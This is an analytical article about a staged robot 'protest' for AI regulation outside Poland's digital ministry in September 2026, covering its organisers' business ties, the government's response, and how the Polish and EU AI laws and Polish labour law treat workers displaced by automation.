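# The robot protest in Warsaw on 7 September 2026

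## What happened outside the ministry

On Monday 7 September 2026, a Polish initiative called Democratism brought around 30 robots to the front of the Ministry of Digital Affairs in Warsaw and presented them as protesters. The robots waved flags and walked about while loudspeakers played slogans calling for artificial intelligence (AI) regulation and job protection. Delta Robots, a company from the southern city of Opole that rents out robots for events, had launched Democratism shortly before and supplied the machines. The Polish president had signed a law in July to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, but the organisers wanted the state to do more for workers.

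"Protest" is a convenient name for the event, but people planned and ran it, and the robots had no demands of their own. Some coverage played with the idea that the robots were acting on their own, as in the tabloid Super Express' headline *Niewiarygodne sceny! Pierwszy w historii bunt robotów* ("Unbelievable scenes! The first robot revolt in history"). In *Roboty protestowały w stolicy. Warszawa pierwsza przeżyła bunt maszyn?*, Malinowski (2026) wrote on the Polish technology site Instalki.pl that robots cannot yet protest by themselves and that people supervised these ones. TechSpot, another technology site, also noted that the machines had not decided to take anyone's side. The public broadcaster Polskie Radio put the word "protest" in quotation marks in its headline *Robots stage 'protest' demanding stricter AI rules in Poland* (2026).

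### The event itself

Much of the English-language coverage is based on one dispatch by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), which The Straits Times published as *Robots take to Warsaw streets to protest rampant AI* (2026). AFP counted around 30 robots, some humanoid and some four-legged, but did not say how many there were of each. One of the humanoids was named Garry, according to a photo caption in Super Express, which had its own reporter at the scene. The tabloid posted its story at 14:44 with the minister's words already in the headline, so the protest was probably under way, and the minister had probably come and spoken, by early afternoon.

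The recorded slogans came from loudspeakers, which Malinowski said the organisers had set up around the robots. AFP heard "Time for rules", "Don't wait, regulate" and "Defend workplaces". The news site Notes from Poland (2026) also reported a chant demanding rules, regulations and a law, and another that added the protection of jobs to "Don't wait, regulate", which looks like a longer version of the one AFP heard. Notes from Poland wrote that the robots chanted, while AFP put the verb in quotation marks, perhaps because the sound came from the speakers.

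Reports differ on how the robots moved. AFP reported that they marched in circles, as did IntelliNews' *Robots march in Warsaw calling for AI rules and job protections* (2026), which ran beside footage that Democratism had posted on Facebook. Notes from Poland described robots standing in several rows and waving Polish flags. Both descriptions are probably accurate, since the thirty robots could have stood in formation for part of the event and some or all of them could have walked at another point. Several of the outlets that mention circles were working from AFP's text, so the number of such outlets is not corroboration. TechSpot also reported that the robots held signs, which neither AFP nor Notes from Poland mentions. The picture at the top of Malinowski's article is not evidence of what happened, because its credit line attributes it to an AI image generator.

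Journalists could also question one of the robots, which AFP identified as an A3, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Agibot. AFP reported its answer that the robots were there to show "that this technology is already a reality". The organisers' spokesman gave AFP much the same explanation, saying the robots were there to attract attention and to show what such machines can already do, and therefore how urgent the matter was. The A3's reply is best read as part of the organisers' message, whether a person scripted it or software composed it on the spot.

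Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, came out of the building to talk to the organisers. He told them that uncontrolled AI models inside humanoids were a major problem. Malinowski considered the protest partly successful simply because the minister had come out to talk.

### Grzegorz Kuliś and his companies

The spokesman, Grzegorz Kuliś, told AFP that the organisers wanted to draw attention to the possibility that humanoid robots could replace people, and that AI could replace them in "cognitive work". This is more often called knowledge work, and means work done mainly with information, such as analysis, writing, programming or administration. The protest showed only the robots, because the AI that might take over an analyst's tasks is software and has no body.

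Kuliś has a background in recruitment. His speaker profile for a business conference, European Economic Congress' *Grzegorz Kuliś* (2023), describes him as president and co-owner of the Weegree Group, which works in employment outsourcing, IT and personnel consulting. It says he has 20 years in the trade and initiated a national convention of employment agencies. AFP gave his current posts as chief information officer of a robotics company and chief executive of an employment agency, without naming either firm. *Robot revolt?* (Hajdari, 2026), a Euronews report, identified the agency as Weegree and said both businesses are based in Opole. The robotics company is Delta Robots, with which Notes from Poland directly associates him.

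AFP also reported that Kuliś had served two terms on the Labour Market Council, which advises the Ministry of Family, Labour and Social Policy. This bears on how seriously to take him, since it would mean he had discussed employment policy with the ministry alongside unions, employers and local government. He is not among the 22 members on the official list for the current term, gov.pl's *Lista członkiń i członków Rady Rynku Pracy kadencji 2025-2029*. His 2023 conference profile lists the Regional Labour Market Council in Opole but not the national one. He may have served on both at different times, with the profile listing only the post he then held, or AFP, or Kuliś in conversation with AFP, may have confused the two. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely because AFP's wording is specific about the ministry, but AFP is the only source for the two national terms.

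Delta Robots grew out of Weegree, a company that employed more than a thousand people by 2025, according to the city of Opole's profile of local businesses, Opole.pl's *Made in Opole* (2025). About ten years earlier, Weegree had signed its first licence agreement for Pepper, a robot that greets visitors and answers their questions. Kamil Gawron, the company's director of robotics, said that the firm knew how to employ people, so it decided to try "employing" robots too. The robotics business became a separate brand, Weagree One, which was later renamed Delta Robots. By September 2025 it was serving 100 to 150 events a year across Europe. It offered robot receptionists, waiters and a barman, along with walking humanoids and dog-like machines made by Unitree, which the profile called the stars of such events. The firm had also placed robots with banks and schools. During the Covid pandemic,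 six of its robots took temperatures and helped with children's rehabilitation at a hospital in Sosnowiec.

Gawron told the city that robots were there to support people, not to replace them, and that Poland's demographics had left it short of workers. A year later his colleague Kuliś warned outside the ministry that robots might replace people. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, since Gawron was describing the present and Kuliś a possible future, but the emphasis had changed considerably.

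The city's profile describes Delta Robots as a firm that imports robots, programs them and adapts them for clients. Malinowski calls it a distributor, and the one machine that AFP identified by model carries another manufacturer's name. Hajdari, citing the local outlet Opolska360, wrote that Delta Robots had built the machines in the protest and had been producing humanoids and quadrupeds for more than a decade, but this is probably a misunderstanding. The decade fits the age of the firm's robotics business, which began with Pepper.

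Democratism, the newest of the three organisations, is concerned with what robots may do to employment. IntelliNews quotes its website as describing it as "a social movement", but calls it an NGO in a photo caption. Notes from Poland traced it back to Delta Robots, the robot rental company that grew out of an Opole recruitment business, and found that the announcement of the robot demonstration was among the first posts on Democratism's social media accounts. Kuliś holds senior positions at both companies and speaks for the movement.

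The reports differ over who organised the protest, and these ties largely explain why. AFP and IntelliNews name Democratism alone. Super Express names Delta Robots and Democratism as joint organisers, and Malinowski, who lists both as his sources, also credits both. Naming only Democratism suggests a civic campaign and leaves out the involvement of a company with robots to rent. Kuliś did not hide the connection. He told Super Express that he and his colleagues work in robotics and install robots in production, and he conceded to another outlet that the campaign had publicity value for the firm.

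### Was it the first of its kind?

Kuliś told Super Express that this was the world's first protest by humanoid robots. Whether that is true depends on how narrowly one reads the claim.

An earlier case took place in London on 23 April 2013, when a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Article 36, one of the campaign's founding members, reports in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) that the campaigners took the press to Parliament Square after the morning's news conference. There, a talking robot named "David Wreckham" handed out bumper stickers and drew a lunchtime audience of tourists and other passers-by. The campaigners ended the action by delivering a letter to the prime minister. Fortune (2013), in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs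 of New NGO Campaign*, adds that the robot was life-size and stood beside a professor of robotics, a Nobel Peace Prize winner and a group of human rights activists.

The idea, as in Warsaw, was to put a machine in front of the legislature or the ministry and use it to call for limits on machines. The execution was much more modest. There was one robot, home-made and wheeled out by activists, according to Solar Daily. It appeared alongside human campaigners, whereas in Warsaw the machines took the place of the crowd. Its message was about weapons and did not mention work.

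By September 2026 robots had also become fairly familiar in political buildings. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that a humanoid called Warchocki, something of a celebrity in Poland, had given a press conference in the Polish parliament. Five days before the protest, a European research network showed 15 robots at the European Parliament in Brussels, according to the German Aerospace Center's *Live robotics demonstration in the European Parliament* (2026). This was a technology demonstration rather than a protest, with scenes of robots helping people at work and in everyday life.

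A robot had been used to campaign for rules on robots thirteen years earlier, so Kuliš was wrong if he meant that this had never been done. He may well be right if he meant only that nobody had previously lined up a group of walking humanoids and called them demonstrators, as no earlier example has come to light. In that case the staging would be new but not the machines, since companies had been renting out walking humanoids for events well before the Warsaw protest.

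### What the dispute is about

Kuliś and Democratism argue that AI and robots are changing work faster than the public or the law is responding, and that workers need protection before the damage is visible. Gawkowski's ministry shares much of this concern but says it is already acting, through the new statute and plans for further bodies. Critics see the protest as an advertisement for the rental company that owned the robots, and say its warnings fed a panic about jobs that the evidence does not justify.

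Part of the dispute is about motives, which outsiders can only guess at, but the rest can be checked. One checkable question is whether Polish law offers anything to workers whose jobs are taken over by machines. Thirty robots walking and waving flags are evidence of only some abilities, and which ones depends largely on how much people were steering them. Estimates of how many Polish jobs are at risk vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The organisers said they wanted to start a public debate, and it is possible to check whether one followed.

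## The organisers' case: change is coming faster than the rules

Democratism's argument is mainly about timing. The organisers accept that AI and robots will change work and do not want to stop that, but they want debate and legislation to come before machines take over workers' jobs.

The organisers make one argument across a website, some Facebook posts and Kuliś's interviews. Capable robots are already on sale. Robots could take over physical jobs while AI software takes over knowledge work, so people who lost one kind of job could not count on finding the other. Companies may adopt the machines faster than workers can retrain or the state can respond. Since workers would bear much of the harm, they should help write the rules.

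Even a moderate chance of sudden, widespread job losses would be reason enough to prepare, because a country needs years to build a retraining system, while a company can cut jobs in months. Kuliś sometimes made the argument in this cautious form, as when he told AFP, "If we don't react now, we may soon have a problem". At other times he was much less guarded, telling Super Express that the effects on the labour market would be "spectacularly dangerous" and without precedent. The cautious version is stronger because it still holds if the more alarming forecasts turn out to be too high.

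### Why the organisers used robots

Democratism wrote on Facebook, "30 robots. One message: the future is already here." According to IntelliNews, the organisers wanted to make the consequences of rapid technological development more tangible. In a later post, they said the robots had served their purpose, which was to "put an urgent issue in front of the public".

Kuliś also cited the robots themselves as evidence. "These robots can already move around freely, they're already 'protesting'," he told AFP. Hajdari remarked that this left open whether a machine playing a pre-loaded chant is protesting at all. A more serious problem is that a robot that can walk and wave a flag may still be unable to do anyone's job at a price an employer would pay.

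Two-thirds of the board members in a worldwide study by the consultancy Capgemini predicted that humanoids would transform their industries and help with labour shortages, the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita reported in July in *Humanoid będzie twoim kolegą z pracy?* (2026). Executives have been wrong about robots before. The article also quoted the view that robotics has a long history of excessive promises, but that AI, data and engineering have now matured together.

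### Warnings from people who sell robots

Kuliś argued that his work at a robot company was a reason to listen to his warnings about robots. He told Polskie Radio that people who work in high technology every day feel its impact "somewhat more acutely than other members of society", and therefore have a responsibility to alert everyone else. He told AFP that the changes "personally frighten us". In remarks that Notes from Poland quoted from the news site Gazeta.pl, he said that "even though we're deploying robots, we're also humans".

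This has some merit, because a company that installs robots learns early what they cost, which tasks they fail at and what clients want them for. Kuliś's other job, heading an employment agency, may be even more informative, since an agency head could notice employers asking for fewer people before official statistics showed it. People also tend to trust a warning more when it goes against the speaker's interests, as a robot dealer's call for rules on robots might seem to.

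But the warning did not clearly go against Delta Robots' interests. Warning that robots may soon replace workers also implies that the robots work well, and Kuliś conceded that the campaign had publicity value. In his reported remarks he cited national estimates of the jobs at risk but, despite his position, gave no figures from either company on how many posts robots had filled or how many vacancies had disappeared.

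The accounts on record of Delta Robots' experience are more reassuring than Kuliś's warning. Gawron, who also presented robots as a support for workers, told the city of Opole in 2025 that people mostly reacted to them with curiosity and enthusiasm, and less often with fear, according to Opole.pl. Kuliś could reply that the technology improved a great deal in the following year. The firm's client records would be a better test, because they could show whether its robots had replaced staff or done work that nobody was available to do.

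### Physical work and knowledge work

Kuliś wanted the debate to cover humanoids and AI software together. Gawron told the city that production had been automated for about fifty years. Machines may now spread through services and offices as well. Opole.pl reported that Delta Robots' range includes AVA, an on-screen AI avatar that can hold a natural conversation and act as a receptionist or adviser, and that the firm's more advanced robots could lead an English lesson. Gawron named information services and education as areas where robots could already support people.

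But receptionists and teachers do much more than hold conversations, and a machine that can do some of a job's tasks may not eliminate the job. Economists use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or change, and a job with high exposure will not necessarily disappear. Kuliś's figures put about 30% of Polish occupations at indirect risk and 5% at direct risk, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how their source distinguished the two kinds of risk.

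The evidence on employment so far mostly counts against Kuliś. Notes from Poland reported his warnings alongside a July analysis from Stanford University, which found that AI's effects on overall employment "are likely small". But that analysis covers AI's effects to date, and Kuliś was talking about what might come next.

Some later testimony is more favourable to the organisers. In Rzeczpospolita's *Za chwilę nie będzie gdzie zdobyć doświadczenia* (2026), published in early December, Izabela Grabowska, a professor at Kozminski University in Warsaw, said technology was moving into routine mental tasks once done by well-educated employees, including programmers, lawyers, accountants and analysts. She was particularly concerned that young people may find fewer places to get their first experience. The article ran under a headline about a wave of "non-hiring".

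Her view and the Stanford finding could both be right. Firms can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, so the effect on total employment would at first be small. The damage could then build up before it was easy to see, much as Democratism fears. Kuliś wants rules to serve as "a shield protecting workers", but protecting people who already have jobs would do little for those who can't get hired. Grabowska was giving an expert's judgement, however, and confirming it would require data on entry-level hiring in Poland.

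### The breakwater

"We are not against technology," Democratism wrote on Facebook. "We are asking one question: are we ready for the speed of change?" It claims on its website that AI and robotics are advancing faster than the public debate about their consequences. This is easy to accept, since public debate trails behind most technologies. Kuliś made a stronger claim to Super Express, that change could come too quickly for workers and the state to prepare.

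He told the newspaper that the first wave would hit the labour market, which would act as a *falochron*, or breakwater. He seems to have meant that society will feel AI first and hardest at work. The comparison also suggests why people with secure jobs should care, since the effects could spread beyond the labour market. If many people lost their wages, the state would collect less tax and pay out more in benefits.

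Kuliś thought Poland especially vulnerable because it does not lead in developing these technologies and may mainly receive them from others. His reasoning was probably that such a country has little influence over how the machines are designed or how quickly they arrive, and that much of the profit goes abroad while any job losses happen at home. Delta Robots, for example, imports its machines. But a country that adopts a technology late can also learn from the mistakes of early adopters, a point Kuliś did not address in his reported remarks.

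The best reason to doubt the urgency is that physical machines usually spread slowly. Money.pl's *Humanoidalne roboty wejdą do domów w USA* (2026), published in late November, carried a forecast that household humanoids would reach the American market in five to 15 years, with economic effects lasting for decades. If that is right, Poland has some time to legislate, at least on household humanoids. The article also described the expected effects as a shock, which is a reason to use that time well. The forecast doesn't make rules for AI software less urgent, because a company can start using the software as soon as it buys a subscription.

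### Migrants by cable and by container

Kuliś compared the arrival of AI and robots to migration. Poles constantly debate the impact of migrants, he said, yet "the vast majority of 'migrants'" will be machines. He predicted that some would come from across the Atlantic through undersea cables as AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The rest would be humanoid robots arriving "in shipping containers from China", Notes from Poland quoted him as saying.

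Kuliś's main complaint here is that Poles argue at length about one source of competition for jobs and hardly at all about another that he expects to be much larger. He also repeats his worry about dependence on American software and Chinese hardware. One could add that many foreign workers need a permit to take a job in Poland, while an AI agent doing the same tasks does not.

Haszczyński (2026) had already connected migration and AI in *W dyskusjach o wpływie migrantów oraz AI na rynek pracy*, a column that Rzeczpospolita published two and a half weeks before the protest. He complained that debates about one left out the other. He often read that Europe could not manage without millions of immigrants, and just as often that AI and robots would soon eliminate whole professions, or even work itself. He also insisted that immigrants are people and not just labour, and Kuliś's comparison fails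 on this point. Migrants earn wages, spend them locally and have rights, whereas a robot is equipment whose earnings go to its owner. The comparison may get people's attention, but it does so partly by drawing on anxiety about migration.

A survey published two weeks after the protest partly supports Kuliś, since it suggests that Polish employers expect more from machines than from migrants. In Rzeczpospolita's *Niedobór rąk do pracy?* (2026), 63% of Polish firms gave technology a large or key role in easing labour shortages, while 20% gave recruitment from abroad such a role. But the survey was about shortages, and a machine that does work employers can't find anyone to do hasn't taken anybody's job, so the result fits Gawron's account of robots at least as well as Kuliś's.

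### A say for the people affected

Democratism wants "to bring people into shaping the rules of that change", according to its website, which IntelliNews quoted. It argues that decisions about AI, robots and employment should involve the people they affect. One reason is fairness, and another is that workers often know things about their jobs that managers and legislators do not, such as which tasks a machine would do badly.

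Democratism has not explained how people would take part. It could have asked for a formal role for trade unions, or backed a scheme like the one in *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026), which summarises proposals from a report that Spain's labour ministry commissioned. The paper recommends that employees elect representatives to company boards, with the same legal rights and duties as other directors. The stated purpose is to draw on workers' views and "tacit knowledge" when a firm develops or deploys AI.

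The campaign may also discourage the participation it wants if convincing people that their jobs are going leaves some of them resigned rather than active. *Perceiving AI as labour-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2025) used large-scale survey data from European countries and found that the public tends to see AI as replacing jobs rather than creating them. People who held this view also tended to be less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. Democratism's website had collected only 61 signatures when Notes from Poland checked, though a new campaign could start slowly for many reasons.

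### What Democratism asks for

Kuliś told the local outlet Opolska360 that he hoped the movement would become international and that the aim was "not to fight change, robotics or technological development", as Hajdari reported. This sets Democratism apart from campaigns to ban or pause a technology. The movement expects some people to gain from automation, while others "may need to retrain or adapt to completely different roles".

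Democratism's demands are mostly questions. In the statement Notes from Poland quoted, it wanted society to discuss who is responsible for preparing people, how to protect workers during the transition and how retraining should work. On its website, it calls for rules that link technological progress with accountability, job security and preparation for a changing labour market. It did not propose a draft law, a tax, a fund or a deadline in any of these statements.

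Ordinary citizens have been more specific. In March 2026, a contributor named Alessio was discussing a proposal on the European Union's forum for citizens' initiatives for a new EU law to extend the AI Act. The law would protect workers from automation, reduce working hours in proportion to AI's advance, give public money to non-profit, open-source AI, and put AI systems under democratic control sector by sector. Alessio named the treaty articles that would be its legal basis, Article 114 on the internal market and Article 153 on social policy. All of this is open to challenge, but it is detailed enough for a lawyer or an employer to say what is wrong with it.

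Democratism can fairly answer that it set out to start a debate, and that a finished bill would have decided the outcome in advance. That answer fits its website better than its slogans, since "Don't wait, regulate" demands laws now. Deciding who pays is the difficult part. If employers who automate had to fund retraining, for example, the cost would fall on companies like those Delta Robots serves, and perhaps on Delta Robots too.

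Kuliś came closest to a specific demand when he criticised the government. In an AFP video that Malinowski included in his article, he accepted that the ministry was doing something about AI and humanoids, but said "we believe they are not doing enough". He also said that Poland's AI legislation gave workers affected by automation too little practical protection.

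## The government's answer and what Polish law does for workers

Gawkowski told the organisers that his ministry's aims matched their concerns and that "people come first", a remark Notes from Poland took from the broadcaster Eska. He announced a commission on AI development and safety, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI products under supervision before wider use. He also said that Poland had been the first EU country to introduce oversight of the AI market.

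The minister's warning about uncontrolled AI models in humanoids was about safety. He expected the machines to keep evolving as robotisation advanced, according to the AFP dispatch in The Straits Times. Kuliś had come to talk about jobs, which is a largely separate problem. A humanoid with an uncontrolled model might injure someone, but even a perfectly controlled one can take over a warehouse worker's job. Better control would probably lead employers to buy more humanoids, since they prefer machines that behave predictably. The minister could therefore keep every promise he made about control without addressing the organisers' main worry.

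### Was Poland first?

IntelliNews took the minister's claim about market oversight from the local outlet Opolska360, so his exact words are uncertain. As reported, the claim is wrong. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervision agency by royal decree in 2023. Denmark passed a law in May 2025 naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act there, and it took effect that August. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025. All three acted before Poland, whose statute dates from July 2026.

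Gawkowski may have meant something narrower, or that Poland was among the first. But Poland's oversight was still incomplete on the day he spoke. The new supervisory body had no chair, and its powers to inspect and fine companies were not due to take effect for another seven weeks.

### A bill or a law?

When Kuliś complained about the lack of protection for workers, he was criticising a draft law on AI systems, according to Notes from Poland. The draft had already become law by then, though Notes from Poland wrote that it was before the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The Sejm passed it on 11 June, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026). The final text is dated 3 July, probably because the Sejm had to vote again on amendments from the Senate, the upper house. President Karol Nawrocki had signed it by 24 July, when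 Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) reported the signature. The official journal, Dziennik Ustaw, published it on 27 July as item 1003, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). Most of the act's general provisions took effect on 11 August, almost four weeks before the protest.

Notes from Poland probably meant the July act, since its description matches the act's title almost word for word and no second bill of that kind has come to light. Related business in the Sejm that week may explain the mistake. On 4 September, Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*, reported that the Sejm had changed its rules of procedure to settle who could nominate the new commission's chair. A casual reader could have mistaken this for work on the act itself. Kuliś may also have been repeating a criticism he first made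 while the bill was in parliament. Either way, his objection is worth testing against the text in force.

### The commission since September

Polish law already required Gawkowski's planned commission. The AI systems act created it and required parliament to appoint a chair by 11 October and the chair to call the first meeting by 11 November.

Three days after the protest, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026) called on the speakers of both houses of parliament to publish the list of candidates to chair the regulator, KRiBSI, and to hold a public hearing. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, a Polish group that campaigns for open government, made the appeal, and 21 other civil society organisations joined it. On 15 September the Senate publicly questioned a candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, for about an hour and a half. Civil society groups asked her about the regulator's independence, among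 other things, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026).

They had some reason to ask. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) indicates that Krzypkowska had earlier run the digital affairs ministry's research and innovation department. The act declares the commission's members independent, but ministry employees do its office work and inspections, and it shares the ministry's address.

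The Sejm appointed her on 18 September, subject to the Senate's consent, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Sejm powołał szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). The Senate presumably agreed quickly, because by 30 September she was giving interviews as chair. The commission Gawkowski had promised (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji) was set up on the statutory timetable. By early November it had announced on its website that it had held its first meeting, that its online services were running and that it had begun recruiting an advisory council.

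The sandboxes are further behind. Krzypkowska told the Senate that they were "really a priority" for her, and wanted them to offer companies a technical environment and expert help as well as legal advice. But in early November, the commission's website had menu entries for complaints and legal opinions and none for sandboxes. The missing entry is weak evidence, since the commission could have announced a sandbox elsewhere, but there is no sign that it had opened one to applicants.

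### What the act contains

The commission has seven members: the chair, two deputies, and one person each from the authorities for competition and consumer protection, financial supervision, broadcasting, and electronic communications. The labour inspectorate has no seat. Parliament capped the act's cost to the state budget at 9.3 million zlotys in 2026 and 23.74 million in 2027. That money has to cover the supervision of AI across the whole economy.

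Companies get at least seven days' notice of an inspection, and inspectors normally work remotely. They can demand documents, emails and access to computer systems. If they suspect harm to people's life, health, safety or fundamental rights, the commission can send them to the premises without the seven days' notice. If inspectors find a breach, the commission first issues recommendations, usually with at least 30 days to comply. If the company ignores them, formal proceedings can follow and last up to six months.

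During proceedings, the commission can issue a warning that lists what the company should fix. It can end the proceedings by ordering the company to undo the effects of a breach within 14 days. If an AI system poses a direct risk to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, the commission can order the operator to stop using it at once. Ignoring an order to stop is an offence punishable by a fine or a non-custodial sentence. Companies can appeal to a specialised court in Warsaw.

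The Polish act adopts the AI Act's scale of fines. A company that uses a banned form of AI can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by employers who use high-risk systems, the limits are €15 million or 3%. Smaller firms face the lower of the two amounts. The Polish act adds a discount of 20% to 70% for a company that stops the breach, discloses everything and reaches a settlement, or up to 90% if the company reported itself.

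Anyone can complain to the commission, including a worker or a trade union. The complaint must describe the AI system and explain why the complainant thinks someone broke the AI Act or the Polish act. But only the company under investigation is a party to the proceedings, so the complainant has no appeal under the act if the commission does nothing. Any fine goes to the state budget.

For 150 zlotys, a business can ask the commission how the rules apply to its case and receive a binding answer, normally within 30 days. If the commission misses the deadline, the company's own reading of the law stands. Workers cannot use this service, so a worker who wants to know whether her employer's software is legal has to file a complaint.

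In a sandbox, selected companies would test AI systems for six to 12 months. They could receive help with compliance, or permission to depart from some of the AI Act's paperwork requirements, such as technical documentation and conformity assessment. Small and medium-sized firms would pay nothing. A sandbox could show that an invoicing program is accurate and secure, but the act does not require the commission to consider how many clerks the program would replace.

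The act's provisions on the commission's basic structure and the sandbox took effect on 11 August. Those on inspections, complaints, legal opinions and fines took effect on 28 October, three months after publication. According to the headline of Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), the first complaints were already coming in at the end of September.

### Where workers appear in it

Most of the act's references to employees concern the ministry staff who work for the commission. It covers workers in general mainly in two places. If a company breaks the rules, the commission can tell it to inform the people its AI system affects, and the act names employees among them. Trade unions and the Chief Labour Inspector can also nominate candidates for the Social Council on AI, an advisory body of nine to 15 members.

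Democratism wanted the people affected by AI to help shape its rules, and the council is the part of the act that comes closest to this. It can issue opinions on its own initiative and ask the commission to open proceedings against a company. But the commission picks the members, who must know about AI and have experience with it. Employers' associations and industry chambers can nominate people too. Unions have no guaranteed seat, and the council's opinions are not binding.

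The commission could still address employment. Its annual report to the Sejm must describe where AI is heading in Poland, what risks follow and which groups are especially exposed to them. A chair who thought office workers were among those groups could say so in the first report. The commission also comments on government bills about AI and can propose legislation to the digital affairs minister. But Krzypkowska's stated priorities were mainly sandboxes, legal certainty for companies, education and deepfakes.

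### What the AI Act asks of employers

The Polish act mostly sets up enforcement. The substantive rules for employers are in the AI Act, which applies directly in Poland, and they depend on what a system is for.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that use biometric data to deduce whether someone belongs to a trade union. Krzypkowska told the Senate that she wanted emotion assessment at work in the commission's first inspection plan, so the ban on it is the workplace rule most likely to be enforced soon. She also planned to include "undressing" apps and tools that create images of child sexual abuse, because new EU bans on those were to apply from 2 December 2026.

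A second group of uses is legal but "high-risk". In employment, this group includes AI systems used to recruit people, such as programs that filter applications. It also includes systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Systems that perform only narrow supporting tasks do not count as high-risk unless they profile people.

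An employer using such a system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee it, with the authority to intervene. The employer must also watch for problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Before introducing the system at a workplace, the employer must tell the workers concerned and their representatives. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation of the system's role in it.

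These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, five weeks before the protest. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Kuliś could have made a strong, specific complaint about this delay, but he did not mention it in his reported remarks.

The AI Act bans a call centre from using software that listens for irritation in its agents' voices. If the company uses software to score the agents' performance, it will have to tell them and supervise the scoring from December 2027. If it dismisses all the agents and has a voice bot answer the phones, the bot's supplier must have designed it to let callers know that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The Act does not protect the agents in that case.

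### One clerk

The same gap appears in more detail in an ordinary dismissal. Suppose a clerk with a permanent contract has spent five years entering and checking invoices for a company with 60 employees. The company buys software that does the work, abolishes her post and gives her notice.

The AI Act does not help a clerk whose company brings in software to read invoices. The software makes no decisions about people, so it is not high-risk, and the Act does not require the company to tell her about it in advance, consult her or retrain her. If the company had five clerks, wanted to keep one and used a second program to rank them, that program would be high-risk. From December 2027 the company would have to announce it beforehand and have a person oversee it, and the clerk could ask for an explanation. Until then she would have to rely mainly on EU data protection law, which already restricts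 decisions made entirely by a machine, but neither law would require the company to keep her.

She could complain to the commission under the Polish AI systems act, but she would have no breach to report about the invoicing software. A complaint about the ranking program might lead to an inspection and a fine paid to the state. She could benefit indirectly if a company seeking a settlement chose to commit to repairing the damage it caused, or if the commission decided that the public interest called for submitting its view to a court in an AI case.

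Ordinary labour law gives her far more protection. After five years she is entitled to three months' notice and a written reason, and she can challenge the dismissal in a labour court. The court would check whether her post had really disappeared and whether the company had chosen fairly between her and her colleagues. It would not normally consider whether buying the software was a good idea.

The clerk would also receive two months' pay as severance under Poland's law on collective redundancies, an act of 13 March 2003. The act also covers individual dismissals if the employer has at least 20 employees and the only reason for the dismissal is unrelated to the employee, such as new software. Severance is one month's pay for less than two years of service, two months' pay for two to eight years, and three months' pay for more than eight.

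If the company dismissed ten people within 30 days, the collective rules would apply in full. The threshold rises with the size of the employer: ten people where it has fewer than 100 employees, 10% of the workforce where it has 100 to 299, and 30 people where it has 300 or more. Under these rules, the company would have to consult the unions or other employee representatives, including on ways to avoid the dismissals, and notify the local labour office. If it began hiring for the same kind of work again within 15 months, it would have to take back dismissed employees who had asked to return, though this right would be of little use to someone whose kind of work software now does.

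A works council might have given her some earlier warning. Staff can elect one in businesses with at least 50 employees, and the employer must inform and consult it about expected changes in employment. Her company is big enough, but it has a council only if the employees set one up.

After the dismissal, the clerk could register at the county labour office. If she had worked and paid contributions for long enough, she would normally receive unemployment benefit for 180 days. The office can also pay for training, though she has no automatic right to the course she wants. The National Training Fund subsidises courses for people in work, but the employer normally has to apply. If the company had wanted to keep her, the fund could have paid for her to learn a different job there before hers was cut.

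The EU's European Globalisation Adjustment Fund supports workers displaced by large restructurings. Since 2021 its rules have named digitisation and automation among the causes it covers, and it can pay for retraining and job-search help. As a rule, though, at least 200 people must lose their work, and the national government has to apply. Two hundred companies that each replaced one clerk would usually not qualify, unless the losses were concentrated in one industry and region.

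### Who gets nothing

The clerk would have much less protection if her circumstances were slightly different. If her company had 15 employees, the severance law would not apply. If she worked under a civil-law contract, as many people in Poland do, she would not have the Labour Code's notice period or its protection against unfair dismissal. The 2003 act also excludes temporary agency workers. Kuliś, who heads an employment agency, was well placed to raise that gap.

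The law gives the least protection to people whom a company never hires. A firm that stops recruiting junior clerks because software can do their work has dismissed nobody, so it owes no notice, severance or consultation. The AI Act would protect an applicant if a program rejected her, but it has no rule for a vacancy that the firm never advertises. If Grabowska is right that the damage will come through a lack of first jobs, the people harmed first would be those whom Polish law protects least.

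Kuliś's objection is correct about the AI legislation. The Polish act contains nothing on dismissal, severance or retraining, and the AI Act covers how employers use software on workers but leaves them free to replace workers with it. But the objection is too sweeping if applied to Polish law as a whole, because an employee on a permanent contract at a medium-sized company has modest protection regardless of why her job disappeared.

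### Was this ever the law's job?

The government has a good answer, although Gawkowski is not reported to have given it. The AI Act is largely a product-safety law. Like the EU's rules for toys or lifts, it makes suppliers assess their products and mark them as compliant, and it has national authorities police the market. On this view, a worker who has lost her job should look to labour law and the social security system, and it is a mistake to criticise the AI systems act for neglecting her.

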